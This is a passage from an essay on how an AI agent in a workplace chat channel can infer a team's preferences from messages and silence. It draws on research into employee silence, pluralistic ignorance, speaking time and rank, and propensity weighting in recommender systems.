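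*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. In its studies, 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities after five-minute text discussions. In the larger of the two studies, with 675 people, each group held one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI facilitator that summarized, and one with an AI facilitator that looked for problems such as premature agreement and asked questions.

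Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't support this. The variance in how many messages each member sent, which the researchers used to measure inequality, was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarizer and 2.14 with the questioner. Survey measures of equal participation didn't improve either, and people sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present.

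The two experiments don't quite conflict. Alsobay and colleagues counted groups in which somebody contributed nothing new, while Parisi and colleagues measured the balance of messages in groups so small that few people could stay silent unnoticed. But a team's feeling that its agent includes everyone appears to be poor evidence that it does, and a record of who answered would be better.

Parisi and colleagues also found that facilitators changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioner and 3.8 points less with the summarizer, although they agreed with one another about as much as before. The transcripts suggest this happened partly because facilitators repeated people's proposed divisions of the money, including unusual ones, and so made them more prominent. An agent can have a similar effect by reporting that "the team is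 split", and it helps one side if it begins its question with "The director has suggested daily posts".

### Speaking through the agent

People who stay quiet because they fear the consequences may need more than an invitation to speak. An agent could collect their views privately and raise them in the channel without naming anyone.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried this with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and their instructions led the junior to favour a different option from the seniors. The juniors believed that the seniors would decide their pay. Every group held two discussions, one of them without AI. In the other, half the groups had an AI system that posted its own counterarguments to the majority view, and half had a system that also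 reworded the junior's private messages and posted them as its own.

The private channel backfired. Juniors' sense that it was safe to speak fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale when they had it. They rated their satisfaction with the outcome at 3.25, compared with 5.08 when the AI system posted only its own counterarguments. They typed more with the private channel, about 709 characters against 578 without AI, but that difference wasn't significant under a stricter statistical test. About 80% of decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

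Judging from interviews, one reason is that seniors ignored messages they thought came from a machine, and the juniors saw their own ideas dismissed. But the seniors didn't know the private channel existed. A workplace agent could say openly that a colleague had raised the point. The team might then take it more seriously, but would also learn that somebody disagrees.

A smaller experiment took that more open approach. Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, gave 16 students headsets that showed a virtual character at the table. Students could privately choose a point for the character to say aloud, and everyone knew that its points came from someone in the room. Eight of the 16 used the character to make a point they hadn't made themselves, and three used an anonymous text board that way. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the character's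 13 remarks, four led to related discussion within 20 seconds. The researchers saw nothing comparable after the six posts on the text board.

The experiment had so few students, and no seniors, that it can't show that openness made the difference, but it did reveal some practical problems. One student worried that someone else would get credit for a good idea, and another said the character sometimes spoke after the group had moved on. Shen and colleagues also warn that repeated remarks from one author can look like a position several people share. That would bring back participation bias, because the engineer could post five anonymous messages instead of five emoji. An agent has access to who sent each message, so it can prevent this by counting each person once.

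A private poll is simpler, but votes are hard to keep secret in a team of seven. If the agent posts a result of five to two, the director and the engineer, who know each other's views, can work out that all five of their colleagues voted against them. Posting only "Most people prefer the digest" would at least leave open the possibility that one of the five had voted for daily posts.

### Guarded answers

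People who won't put a 👎 under the director's post may not answer a poll frankly either. Suppose the poll identifies the right format only 80% of the time, whichever format that is. For the agent that was 60% sure of daily posts, the poll would cut the expected loss from 12 minutes a week to 6, rather than to zero, so a 14-minute poll would save more time than it takes if the format lasts at least three weeks. The agent that was 92% sure would gain nothing, because even if the poll favoured the digest, the agent would still be 74% sure of daily posts and would write them anyway. The poll would waste everyone's time and let people wrongly believe that their answers counted.

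Answers are more useful if the agent can account for which way coworkers shade them. When people tend to say what the director would like to hear, a poll in favour of daily posts is weak evidence of what they want, but five votes for the digest are strong evidence that those five prefer it. The agent can also ask questions that are safer to answer, such as "Would a weekly digest cause you any problems?" instead of "Do you disagree with the director?" If someone still doesn't reply, the agent should record their preference as unknown.

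### Who writes the rules?

Whoever writes the rule for settling disagreements may gain more power than someone who wins one disagreement. A director who prefers daily posts could propose deciding by how strongly people feel, and an engineer who argues well could talk the others into it. People can be as reluctant to object in a meeting about rules as in a channel. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, warn that the organizations that most need tools for dissenters may be the least likely to adopt them, or may adopt them in ways that serve the majority.

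Defenders can reply that somebody holds this power under every arrangement. Without a rule, the power belongs to whoever posts most or whoever last edited the agent's instructions. With a written rule, people can at least see what to object to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a standard should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, which is a demanding test. "Majority decides on formats" might pass. "The director's feelings count double" would need a reason, such as the director's responsibility to the client, and the others could then ask whether that reason covers jokes in status posts.

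Coworkers have less reason to write a rule that favors their own side if they agree on it before they know what the next dispute will be about. They can also give the rule an end date, so that it lapses unless they renew it.

Until the team agrees on a format, the agent still has to use something. If it uses only one format, it favours the people who like that one and gives them a reason to put off the discussion. Because this choice is easy to reverse, the agent could announce that it will alternate weekly between daily posts and a digest until the team decides. Neither side would then gain by stalling, and the four people who had said nothing would have tried both.

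## What silence, speaking time and rank reveal at work

Until the team of seven votes or agrees on a rule, its agent has cues from three people and silence from the other four. Decades of research on how people behave at work, mostly done without agents in mind, give little support to assuming, as a general rule, that people who say nothing agree or that the people who say the most speak for the rest. If both assumptions were true, the agent could skip many polls.

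### Why people keep quiet

Employee silence means withholding one's views or concerns at work. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect their staff, distinguishes this from saying little because one has nothing to say, though the two look identical in a channel.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organizations lead employees to withhold information about problems. Their shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, starts with managers, many of whom fear criticism, especially from subordinates, and believe that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. They therefore ask for few opinions, mostly from people likely to share theirs. Employees notice this, discuss it with each other, and conclude that speaking up is risky or pointless. They can easily overestimate the risk. If someone objects to a plan and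 later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even if the objection had nothing to do with it.

Morrison and Milliken warn that top managers may then take the silence for consensus. An agent that saved "no objections to daily posts" in shared memory would make the same mistake and repeat it to everyone who asked. But Morrison and Milliken's paper is a theory of how silence spreads, so it can't show how often silence hides an objection.

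Interviews give some idea of how common the experience is. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. They gave these reasons, and most people gave more than one:

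| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 |
| :-- | --: |
| Their own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| A hierarchy or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| A belief that it would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
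| Concern about harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

Fear of the boss explains only part of this silence. A quarter of the people thought speaking up would be useless, and a fifth wanted to protect somebody, such as a predecessor about to retire. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, uses the standard terms "acquiescent silence" for silence that comes from resignation and "quiescent silence" for silence that comes from fear. A kind director might make people less afraid to speak without doing much to convince them that speaking would help.

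Of the 34, 26 also suggested that their coworkers knew about the same issue and felt equally uncomfortable raising it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," said a woman at an internet consulting firm. Because coworkers can all know about a problem and say nothing, the silence of four of them isn't four separate pieces of evidence that all is well.

These figures don't transfer directly to status reports. The 40 people volunteered from management classes at one university, and "at least once" covers an average of four years in the job. Many had kept quiet about serious matters, such as an incompetent colleague or boss (37.5%) or pay (27.5%). But 35% had kept quiet about problems with how the organization worked or ideas for improving it, which is closer to a disagreement about reports. Among people who could speak up only about some subjects, most felt able to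 discuss specific tasks and projects. The team of seven is therefore probably franker about its reports than the headline figure suggests, though a coworker who only mildly prefers a digest has little reason to risk even slight awkwardness over it.

### Rules that nobody announced

Nobody has to threaten people to keep them quiet. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs held people back even from suggestions meant to help the company. Later surveys indicated that the beliefs were widespread, and measures of five of them helped to predict silence beyond what other explanations could. A blog post, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five, which amount roughly to this:

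- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things, and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will have bad consequences for you.

Suppose the director wrote the first daily post and a colleague would rather have a digest. The colleague has no data showing that digests work better, and replying in the channel would mean contradicting the director in front of five other people. At least three of the five beliefs would discourage the colleague from speaking up, even if this director would have welcomed the objection, because people bring such beliefs from other jobs and bosses. An agent therefore can't conclude from a director's friendly manner that silence means consent.

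Senior people stay quiet as well. In *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, 41% of the managers were often silent, and those responsible for more than 30 employees reported more silence than those with fewer. Malenko, writing about corporate boards, cites a 1989 survey in which 49% of board members felt inhibited about taking a minority position, partly because they didn't want to look uninformed in front of their peers. So even the director may have views that their cues don't show.

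### Talking a lot and holding back a lot

People who speak up a lot may still hold a lot back. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (2021), by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, reports a meta-analysis of earlier studies that found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice (how much people speak up) and silence (how much they withhold). Squaring that gives about 0.02, so differences in how much people speak up account for roughly 2% of the differences in how much they withhold. The fact that the engineer speaks up most is therefore weak evidence that the engineer is withholding little, and an agent's picture of the engineer may be incomplete, as it may be for the other four.

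Over many issues, a person can raise plenty of concerns and suppress plenty of others, even though on any one issue they either raise a concern or don't. The engineer might praise daily posts all week and say nothing about a release date that everyone is going to miss.

Voice and silence also seem to have different causes. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Psych Safety's summary of research covering 162 papers, gives figures for two of them, perceived impact (the belief that speaking up will change something) and psychological safety (the belief that it won't bring harm). Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the predicted variation in voice, and safety for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. The silence figures come from about 12,500 people, compared with more than 50,000 for voice, but a six-month study that questioned people repeatedly found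 the same pattern.

A more recent meta-analysis had a similar result. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson, Griffin and four colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found that burnout was more strongly associated with silence than with voice. This doesn't show which causes which, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that quiet coworkers are mostly content.

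An embedded agent could make the imbalance worse. If the engineer reacts to a post and the agent promptly writes more posts like it, the engineer learns that reacting works. According to Sherf and colleagues, people who believe they have an impact speak up more, so the engineer will probably react more often. The four who have never tried reacting haven't learned that it works, and if they feel unsafe, seeing the engineer succeed won't help them much.

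### When everyone misreads everyone else

Coworkers misread each other's silence too. Pluralistic ignorance arises when most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold a different one. It can sustain itself because each person with a doubt sees nobody objecting and keeps quiet, which makes the group look even more united to the next person.

Company boards provide some of the better workplace evidence. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors, who are board members from outside the company's management. The results supported the theory that outside directors at poorly performing firms underestimate how many colleagues share their worries about strategy and so speak up less, which makes the board less likely to change course. According to the Stanford Social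 Innovation Review, the survey covered more than 200 companies, and the problem was most likely on boards whose members came from different backgrounds and had few friendships with one another. A survey can't prove that the misjudgment caused the silence, but it does collect people's views away from the meeting, which an agent can't do by reading a channel.

The same article describes a small Denver group that campaigned for legal needle exchange. One outspoken board member wanted the group to run an exchange illegally. The others sat through months of meetings about how to do it, and the vice-president, Mary Seawell, assumed that nobody else shared her discomfort. When she finally objected, several people quickly agreed with her. An agent taking minutes before she objected would have recorded one enthusiastic advocate of the plan and no opponents.

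The Abilene paradox (Harvey, 1974) is even harder for an agent to deal with than silence, because people say yes to something they don't want. On a 104-degree afternoon in Coleman, Texas, Harvey's father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to a cafeteria in Abilene. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea, Harvey said it sounded good, and his mother-in-law said that of course she wanted to go. They drove through a dust storm in a car without air conditioning, ate a bad meal and came home four hours later. They then discovered that none of them had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others might be bored.

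A transcript of that afternoon contains a proposal, three clear yeses and, once they were home, Harvey's remark that it had been a great trip. Even an agent that was careful about interpreting silence would have wrongly concluded that the family likes driving to Abilene. O'Reilly's *Decision-Making Pitfall 3*, an extract from a management textbook, calls the paradox basically a form of pluralistic ignorance, and the family seems to have made the same error as the boards, with each person mistaking the others' politeness for a wish to go.

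The evidence for the paradox is thin for such a well-known idea, because Harvey relied on stories. In one, the president, the research vice-president and the research manager of a small company each told a consultant privately that a costly project would fail, but those at a later budget meeting voted unanimously to continue it. In another, Harvey interpreted testimony from the Watergate hearings as an example of the paradox. Because he chose stories that fit, they show that the paradox can happen but not how often it does.

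Appan, Mellarkod and Browne (2005), in *The Role of the Abilene Paradox in Group Requirements Elicitation Processes*, tested the idea in a laboratory. They asked 64 business students to privately rate possible features of a shopping website. A week later they invited the students to sessions in which an analyst gathered requirements from five people, four of whom were working for the researchers. They tested whether students would stick to their private views, and whether support from one of the four planted members helped. The paper reports that it demonstrates the paradox. But in the Abilene paradox everyone hides their private wishes and goes along with the group. The planted members had no such wishes to hide, so the design tests whether one person will go along with a group that looks united.

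Appan and colleagues included the supporter because of Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people conformed much less once one other person broke with the majority. In the team of seven, one coworker has already spoken up for the digest, so any of the silent four who agreed would have had an ally. They are therefore a little less likely to be hiding an objection than if nobody had dissented.

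### What a silence is worth

How far should an agent's belief move when somebody says nothing? It can treat the silence as it would treat a 👍, by comparing how often supporters and objectors would each behave that way:

$$\frac{P(\text{supports} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{objects} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{supports})}{P(\text{objects})} \times \frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{supports})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{objects})}$$

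The left-hand side is the odds that the person supports the proposal, given their silence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the silence, and the second is the supporters' rate of silence divided by the objectors' rate. Silence is evidence of support only if supporters stay silent more often than objectors do.

Take a team where dissent is costly. Supporters stay silent half the time, because agreeing with the director is pleasant and safe, while objectors stay silent 80% of the time. An agent that began at 50% calculates

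$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.38$$

so a silence should lower its belief in support to about 38%. In a team where dissent is cheap, supporters might stay silent 90% of the time, since they have nothing to add, and objectors only 30%. The same silence then raises the belief to 75%.

For the team of seven, the difference is large. The table assumes that the director and the engineer want daily posts, that one coworker wants the digest, and that the four silent people made up their minds independently:

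| | Dissent is costly | Dissent is cheap |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Chance that a given silent coworker wants daily posts | 38% | 75% |
| Expected number of the four who want them | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chance that most of the seven want them | 50% | 95% |

The agent has seen exactly the same messages in both columns. In one team it has learned next to nothing about the majority, and in the other it could reasonably go ahead. (It would still be wrong about this particular team, in which all four prefer the digest. Good inference only makes such errors rarer.)

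If the agent doesn't know which of the two kinds of team it has joined and thinks them equally likely, it should expect supporters to stay silent 70% of the time on average and objectors 55%. A silence then raises its belief that the person is a supporter from 50% to only 56%. That is probably the right level of confidence for an agent in its first month.

Past disagreements with the director, and what happened to the people who disagreed and their suggestions, may show how risky dissent is. A channel full of cheerful arguments that sometimes change the director's mind is good evidence that silence there means consent. A channel with no arguments is much harder to interpret, because a team that agrees about everything and a team that is afraid to disagree leave the same record. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the channel, such as a private poll.

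The rates may differ between people as well as teams. *A Model of Silence, or the Probability of Un Ange Passe* (Utimula, 2025) reviews studies of what silence means in different places. Among the Akan people of West Africa, silence can show respect for someone's status and age. In Japan, it can be a form of rejection, or a way to avoid conflict and keep harmony. Two coworkers in different countries who ignore the same post may therefore mean different things, though a national average is a poor guide to any one person.

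### What speaking time shows

The second assumption was that the people heard most speak for the rest. They certainly appear to. In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, MacLaren and colleagues (2020) studied 256 people in 33 groups who worked together on simulation games and then named the leaders who had emerged. The more someone had talked, the more their group saw them as a leader, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. The "babble hypothesis" is that the amount someone talks, rather than the quality of what they say, affects whether others see them as a leader.

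In *Experiments on the Alteration of Group Structure*, Bavelas, Hastorf and colleagues (1965) gave each member of a discussion small lights that only that member could see. They used the lights to encourage a quiet member to speak and to discourage the others. The quiet member talked more, and the others then ranked that person higher as a leader, even though the lights had given the person no new knowledge or stronger feelings about the topic.

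So talking can make someone seem to have authority. An agent that used the channel to infer who was in charge of status reports could easily pick the engineer by mistake, as a person might. But neither study tested whether the talkers wanted what the group wanted, and looking like a leader is no evidence that they did.

Rank affects who talks. Hashimoto, Mizumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Human Capital Visualization using Speech Amount during Meetings*, measured speech in 203 weekly meetings at one small company over four years. Sales staff spoke 39% less when board members were present, and developers 31% less. Deference may explain this, but so may limited time, since anyone who joins a one-hour meeting leaves less time for the others. Sales staff also spoke 43% less when developers were present, and developers 35% less when sales staff were, although neither group outranked the other.

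The company's meeting format may affect speaking time more than its hierarchy does. Each person had three minutes to report, followed by seven minutes of questions, and speech per person was nearly equal across the four groups of staff. Length of service had almost no correlation with speech overall (−0.03), though the correlation was 0.56 in a subset selected by two years' service. These figures are weak evidence because they come from only about ten employees.

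Gender also affects who speaks, and the effect depends on the voting rule. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had small groups discuss and decide a question of principle. Women on the whole spoke less than men, but the gap disappeared in groups with few women if the decision had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women if the majority decided. In both cases the group needed the women's agreement. This fits the finding that people speak up when they think it will have an effect. It also means that a team's rule for combining its members' views can change the cues an agent would use to estimate what the team wants.

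### What a group loses when a few people dominate

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave a range of tasks to 699 people working in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. Groups in which a few people took most of the speaking turns did worse, with a correlation of about −0.41 between unequal turn-taking and general performance. This suggests that a group loses a good deal by listening mainly to the people who talk most, which would be unlikely if they spoke for the rest.

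Other researchers dispute this. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people. The members' own intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking had no detectable benefit. Riedl and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, then pooled data from more than 1,300 groups and concluded that the general factor of collective intelligence is real, and that how a group works together predicts it better than the members' skill. That supports part of the original claim, but equal turn-taking is only one aspect of working together well, and whether it helps is still unsettled.

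Hidden-profile experiments give firmer evidence. In these experiments, as in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment with three fictional cities, a group can identify the best option only if members share facts that nobody else has. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies. Groups talked far more about facts everyone already knew than about unshared ones, and they were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

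The facts that come up most often in a channel are likely to be those everyone already knew, which is a problem for an agent trying to infer what the team wants. If only one quiet coworker knows that the client never opens the daily post, the agent can't tell from the volume of messages who that coworker is.

Mentioning a fact once may not be enough either. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 text chats in which small groups solved a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each member had first tried it alone. Cards that only one member had picked almost always came up early in the discussion. But of the 56 groups where one person began with the right answer and all the starting answers differed, 79% ended with an average score below what that person had scored alone. Discussion raised the average score across all groups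 from 0.59 to 0.71, but a correct minority's point was often lost even after they had spoken up.

These puzzles have right answers, and a preference for daily posts can't be wrong in the same way. But for preferences as well as puzzles, someone's share of a conversation is a poor measure of how much their contribution should count.

### Do people speak more because they care more?

People who favour learning from behaviour can reasonably reply that writing a message takes effort, and most people won't bother over something that hardly matters to them. The engineer who brings up daily posts five times probably does care about them. People who know more about a subject also tend to have more to say. On this view, an agent that gave everyone equal weight would discard information about how strongly people feel, which is hard to get any other way.

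In the running example, the reply is partly right. With daily posts, their two supporters would gain 8 points in total and the other five people would lose 5, while the cues favor daily posts 8 to 2. Counting cues picks the format with the highest total but makes a fairly close call look lopsided. The counts are less accurate for individuals. The director and the engineer care equally, but the director left three cues and the engineer left five. The other five people have the same mild preference for the digest, but one left two cues and the other four left none.

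Something besides caring must be at work, and the research on voice suggests what. Suppose people speak up when

$$p \times s > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that speaking will change the result, $s$ is how much they would gain if it did, and $c$ is what speaking costs them in effort and awkwardness. For the director, $p$ might be 0.5 and $c$ might be 0.2, so the director will comment on anything worth more than 0.4 points. For a new hire with a $p$ of 0.1 and a $c$ of 0.5, the issue must be worth more than 5 points. No preference in the example is stronger than 4. The new hire could therefore care as much as the director and never say a word.

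Loudness can therefore be a fair guide to how strongly one person feels, because $p$ and $c$ stay roughly the same for that person from one topic to the next. It is a much poorer guide when an agent compares people of different rank. If the engineer usually comments once on a change and has commented five times on this one, the agent can infer that it matters to the engineer, but not that it matters five times as much as it does to someone who commented once.

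Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording what people want before anyone speaks, as Appan and colleagues did with their private ratings. If people speak because they care, each person should say more about the topics they privately rated as important, and two people who gave the same rating should speak about equally, whatever their rank. If people speak because of their rank, the more senior of the two should speak more. A stronger test would be to assign rank at random or make it easier for only some people to speak. If quiet people then express strong views, they already cared but had stayed silent. Researchers could also quiz everyone on the facts beforehand to test whether people who talk more know more.

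I would expect both explanations to hold some truth, as the engineer's five cues suggest.

### From the meeting room to the channel

Most of this evidence comes from meetings, interviews and surveys, and chat differs in ways that make these cues more informative in some respects and less in others. Nobody in a channel has to wait for a turn, and the engineer can write five messages without taking time from the others, so the competition for speaking time that probably explains part of Hashimoto and colleagues' results should mostly disappear. People who need longer to frame a point can take an hour over it.

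Early experiments gave mixed results on whether communicating by text reduces the effects of rank. Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991), in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, compared groups that had one high-status member and three low-status ones. Face to face, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for an option, which gave that option an advantage. By email, participation was more equal, and low-status members were first to argue for an option about as often as high-status members. But Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information*, found that differences persisted in text when people knew one another's status, as they do in a team channel.

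A written objection also lasts. Someone who complains in a meeting can hope that people will soon forget it, but the director or an agent can still find a written message a year later. This probably makes dissent riskier. Emoji reactions take less effort than comments but are no more private, since Slack shows who left each one. Once five people have reacted to the director's post, others can see who hasn't, so the last few people to add a thumbs-up may be responding more to the earlier reactions than to the post.

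The biggest difference between a channel and a meeting may be that someone who is silent in a channel may never have seen the message. Suppose coworkers miss half of all posts. In the team where dissent is risky, supporters now stay silent 75% of the time and objectors 90%, so the agent's belief after a silence is 45% instead of 38%. Where dissent is safe, the rates become 95% and 65%, and the belief rises to 59% instead of 75%. In both teams, the agent learns less from the silence than someone in the room would have.

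## Whether skewed behaviour can be corrected: evidence from recommender systems

An agent in a team channel sees plenty of cues from some coworkers and none from others, and the people it doesn't hear from may want something different. Companies that run recommender systems have worked on the same problem for about twenty years. A recommender system is software that chooses which films, songs, products or posts to show each person, mostly by learning from what people have clicked, watched or rated. Recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026 (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*). Few people will fill in a form about their taste in films, so these companies had to infer it from behaviour, and they had enough data and money to study where the inferences went wrong.

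Most of the differences between a team of seven and Netflix's audience make the agent's job harder. With millions of users, mistakes about individuals tend to cancel out in the averages, and Netflix can test a change on only some of them. It also shows each subscriber a different homepage, so it seldom needs an aggregation rule to settle on one choice for everybody. Coworkers can see who added a 👍 in Slack, whereas people usually watch films in private.

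The last difference may matter less than it seems. In June 2024 the social network X stopped showing users which posts other people had liked. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared 153,704 posts from before and after the change. If embarrassment had been holding people back, likes for politicians, extremists and sex workers should have risen relative to likes for actors and singers. The estimated rise was 1%, and the data were consistent with no change. The 203 users surveyed said they would be slightly more willing to like posts on controversial topics in private, by 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. But nearly half of them hadn't heard about the change before the survey, and people on X can still see who liked their own posts. Similarly, hiding workplace reactions from everyone except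 the director wouldn't reassure people who were worried about the director.

### Missing for a reason

Statisticians distinguish three ways in which data can be missing:

- Data are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with anyone's answers, as when a server fault deletes a tenth of the votes.
- They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the analyst can see. For example, night-shift workers may answer less often, but the analyst knows who works nights.
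- They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing answers themselves, as when people who object stay quiet.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested which of these describes song ratings on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. They asked 5,400 listeners how their feelings about a song affected how often they rated it. About 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", and 78% said the same of songs they hated, but only 37% did of songs they felt neutral about. So ratings were more likely to be missing when listeners had no strong feelings about a song. The five coworkers who mildly prefer a digest are in a similar position.

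The listeners also rated ten songs that the researchers had picked at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than for songs the listeners had chosen to rate. Part of the gap arose because LaunchCast played people more of what they already liked. People's opinions seem to have been stable, since the two ratings mostly agreed in the roughly 1,700 cases where someone rated the same song both by choice and as a random pick. An analyst who saw only the voluntary ratings would therefore have overestimated how much these listeners liked a typical song.

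### How propensity weighting works

An analyst who knows how likely each response was to be observed can correct for the skew with propensity weighting, which counts each observed response in inverse proportion to that probability. Pollsters have long used this method, and *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to predicting ratings.

For the team of seven, the agent could estimate the number of people who want the digest like this:

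$$\hat{D} = \sum_i \frac{o_i \, y_i}{p_i}$$

- $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ wants the digest, and 0 if not.
- $o_i$ is 1 if the agent has seen a cue from that person, and 0 if not.
- $p_i$ is the person's propensity, meaning the chance that the agent would see a cue from them.

The estimate is right on average, and the proof takes three steps:

1. $o_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its average value is $p_i$.
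2. The average value of $o_i y_i / p_i$ is therefore $p_i y_i / p_i$, which is $y_i$.
3. Adding this up over all seven people gives the true number who want the digest.

The proof still holds if coworkers influence one another's decisions to speak, as they certainly do in a channel.

In the running example, both supporters of daily posts have spoken, so each has a propensity of 2 out of 2 and counts once. Only one of the five people who prefer the digest has spoken, so this person has a propensity of 1 out of 5 and counts five times.

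| Method | Daily posts | Weekly digest |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Count every cue | 8 | 2 |
| Count each visible person once | 2 | 1 |
| Weight each visible person by their propensity | 2 | 5 |
| What the seven people prefer | 2 | 5 |

Counting each person once stops the engineer from supplying half the evidence, but it still gets the majority wrong. Weighting gets it right.

Similar corrections work well on large datasets. Schnabel and colleagues filled in a complete table of film ratings, hid about 95% of it in a realistic pattern, and used the rest to judge two sets of predictions. The first set predicted five stars for some one-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. The second predicted five stars for some four-star films, and its true average error was 0.026 stars. Without weights, the estimated errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked far better. With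 weights, the estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

The researchers then trained models on real ratings and tested them on items chosen at random. Weighting reduced the squared error by 48% on LaunchCast song ratings, from 1.891 to 0.989, and by 9% on ratings of coats in a simulated shop, from 1.202 to 1.093. They estimated the propensities for the songs partly from a small random sample of ratings, and those for the coats from facts such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The random sample probably contributed to the larger reduction for songs, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

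### What goes wrong with seven people

The worked example assumes the agent already knows that there were five digest supporters, which is what it was trying to find out. Without that number, it could not know that one in five had spoken.

An honest agent could instead weight each person's comment by the inverse of how often that person usually comments. Suppose the director and the engineer comment on almost everything, and the colleague who spoke up for the digest comments on one topic in five. The weights are then about 1, 1 and 5, and the agent reaches the right answer without knowing it in advance. However, this assumes that the colleague was as likely to speak about this topic as about any other, which is false if people are reluctant to disagree with the director. In the earlier example of such a team, people who agreed with the director spoke half the time and people who disagreed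 spoke 20% of the time. An agent that used the average, 35%, would count each dissenter who spoke about 2.9 times instead of five. On average, it would estimate that 2.9 people support the digest, not far above the two who want daily posts.

Even with the right propensities, the estimate is right only on average. If each of the five digest supporters has a one-in-five chance of speaking, independently of the others, this is what the agent would find:

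| Digest supporters who speak | How often this happens | Estimated number who want the digest |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| None | 33% | 0 |
| One | 41% | 5 |
| Two | 20% | 10 |
| Three or more | 6% | 15 or more |

In a third of such teams, the agent would find no support for the digest. In a quarter, it would estimate at least ten supporters, even though the team has only seven people. The true number is five, and the typical error (one standard deviation) is about 4.5. With a million supporters, the typical error would be only 0.2%, so a method that works for Yahoo can fail for a team.

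Smaller propensities make this worse. If each supporter had a one-in-twenty chance of speaking, the agent would hear from none of them 77% of the time, and any who did speak would each count as twenty people. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) describes clipping, which sets a minimum propensity, as a widely used way to steady the estimates. But clipping also biases them. With a minimum of one half, nobody counts for more than two people, and the team of seven comes out tied at two each. Another fix is to divide by the sum of the weights, which gives a share instead of a headcount. When two supporters speak, the agent would then report 83% support for the digest instead of ten supporters, but it would still report no support when no supporters speak.

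A more ambitious method, the doubly robust estimator, predicts everyone's answer and then uses the weighted responses to correct the predictions. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that the result is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. This is useful on a platform, but in a team the agent would have to predict what the four silent people want, and if it could do that reliably, it would hardly need the weights.

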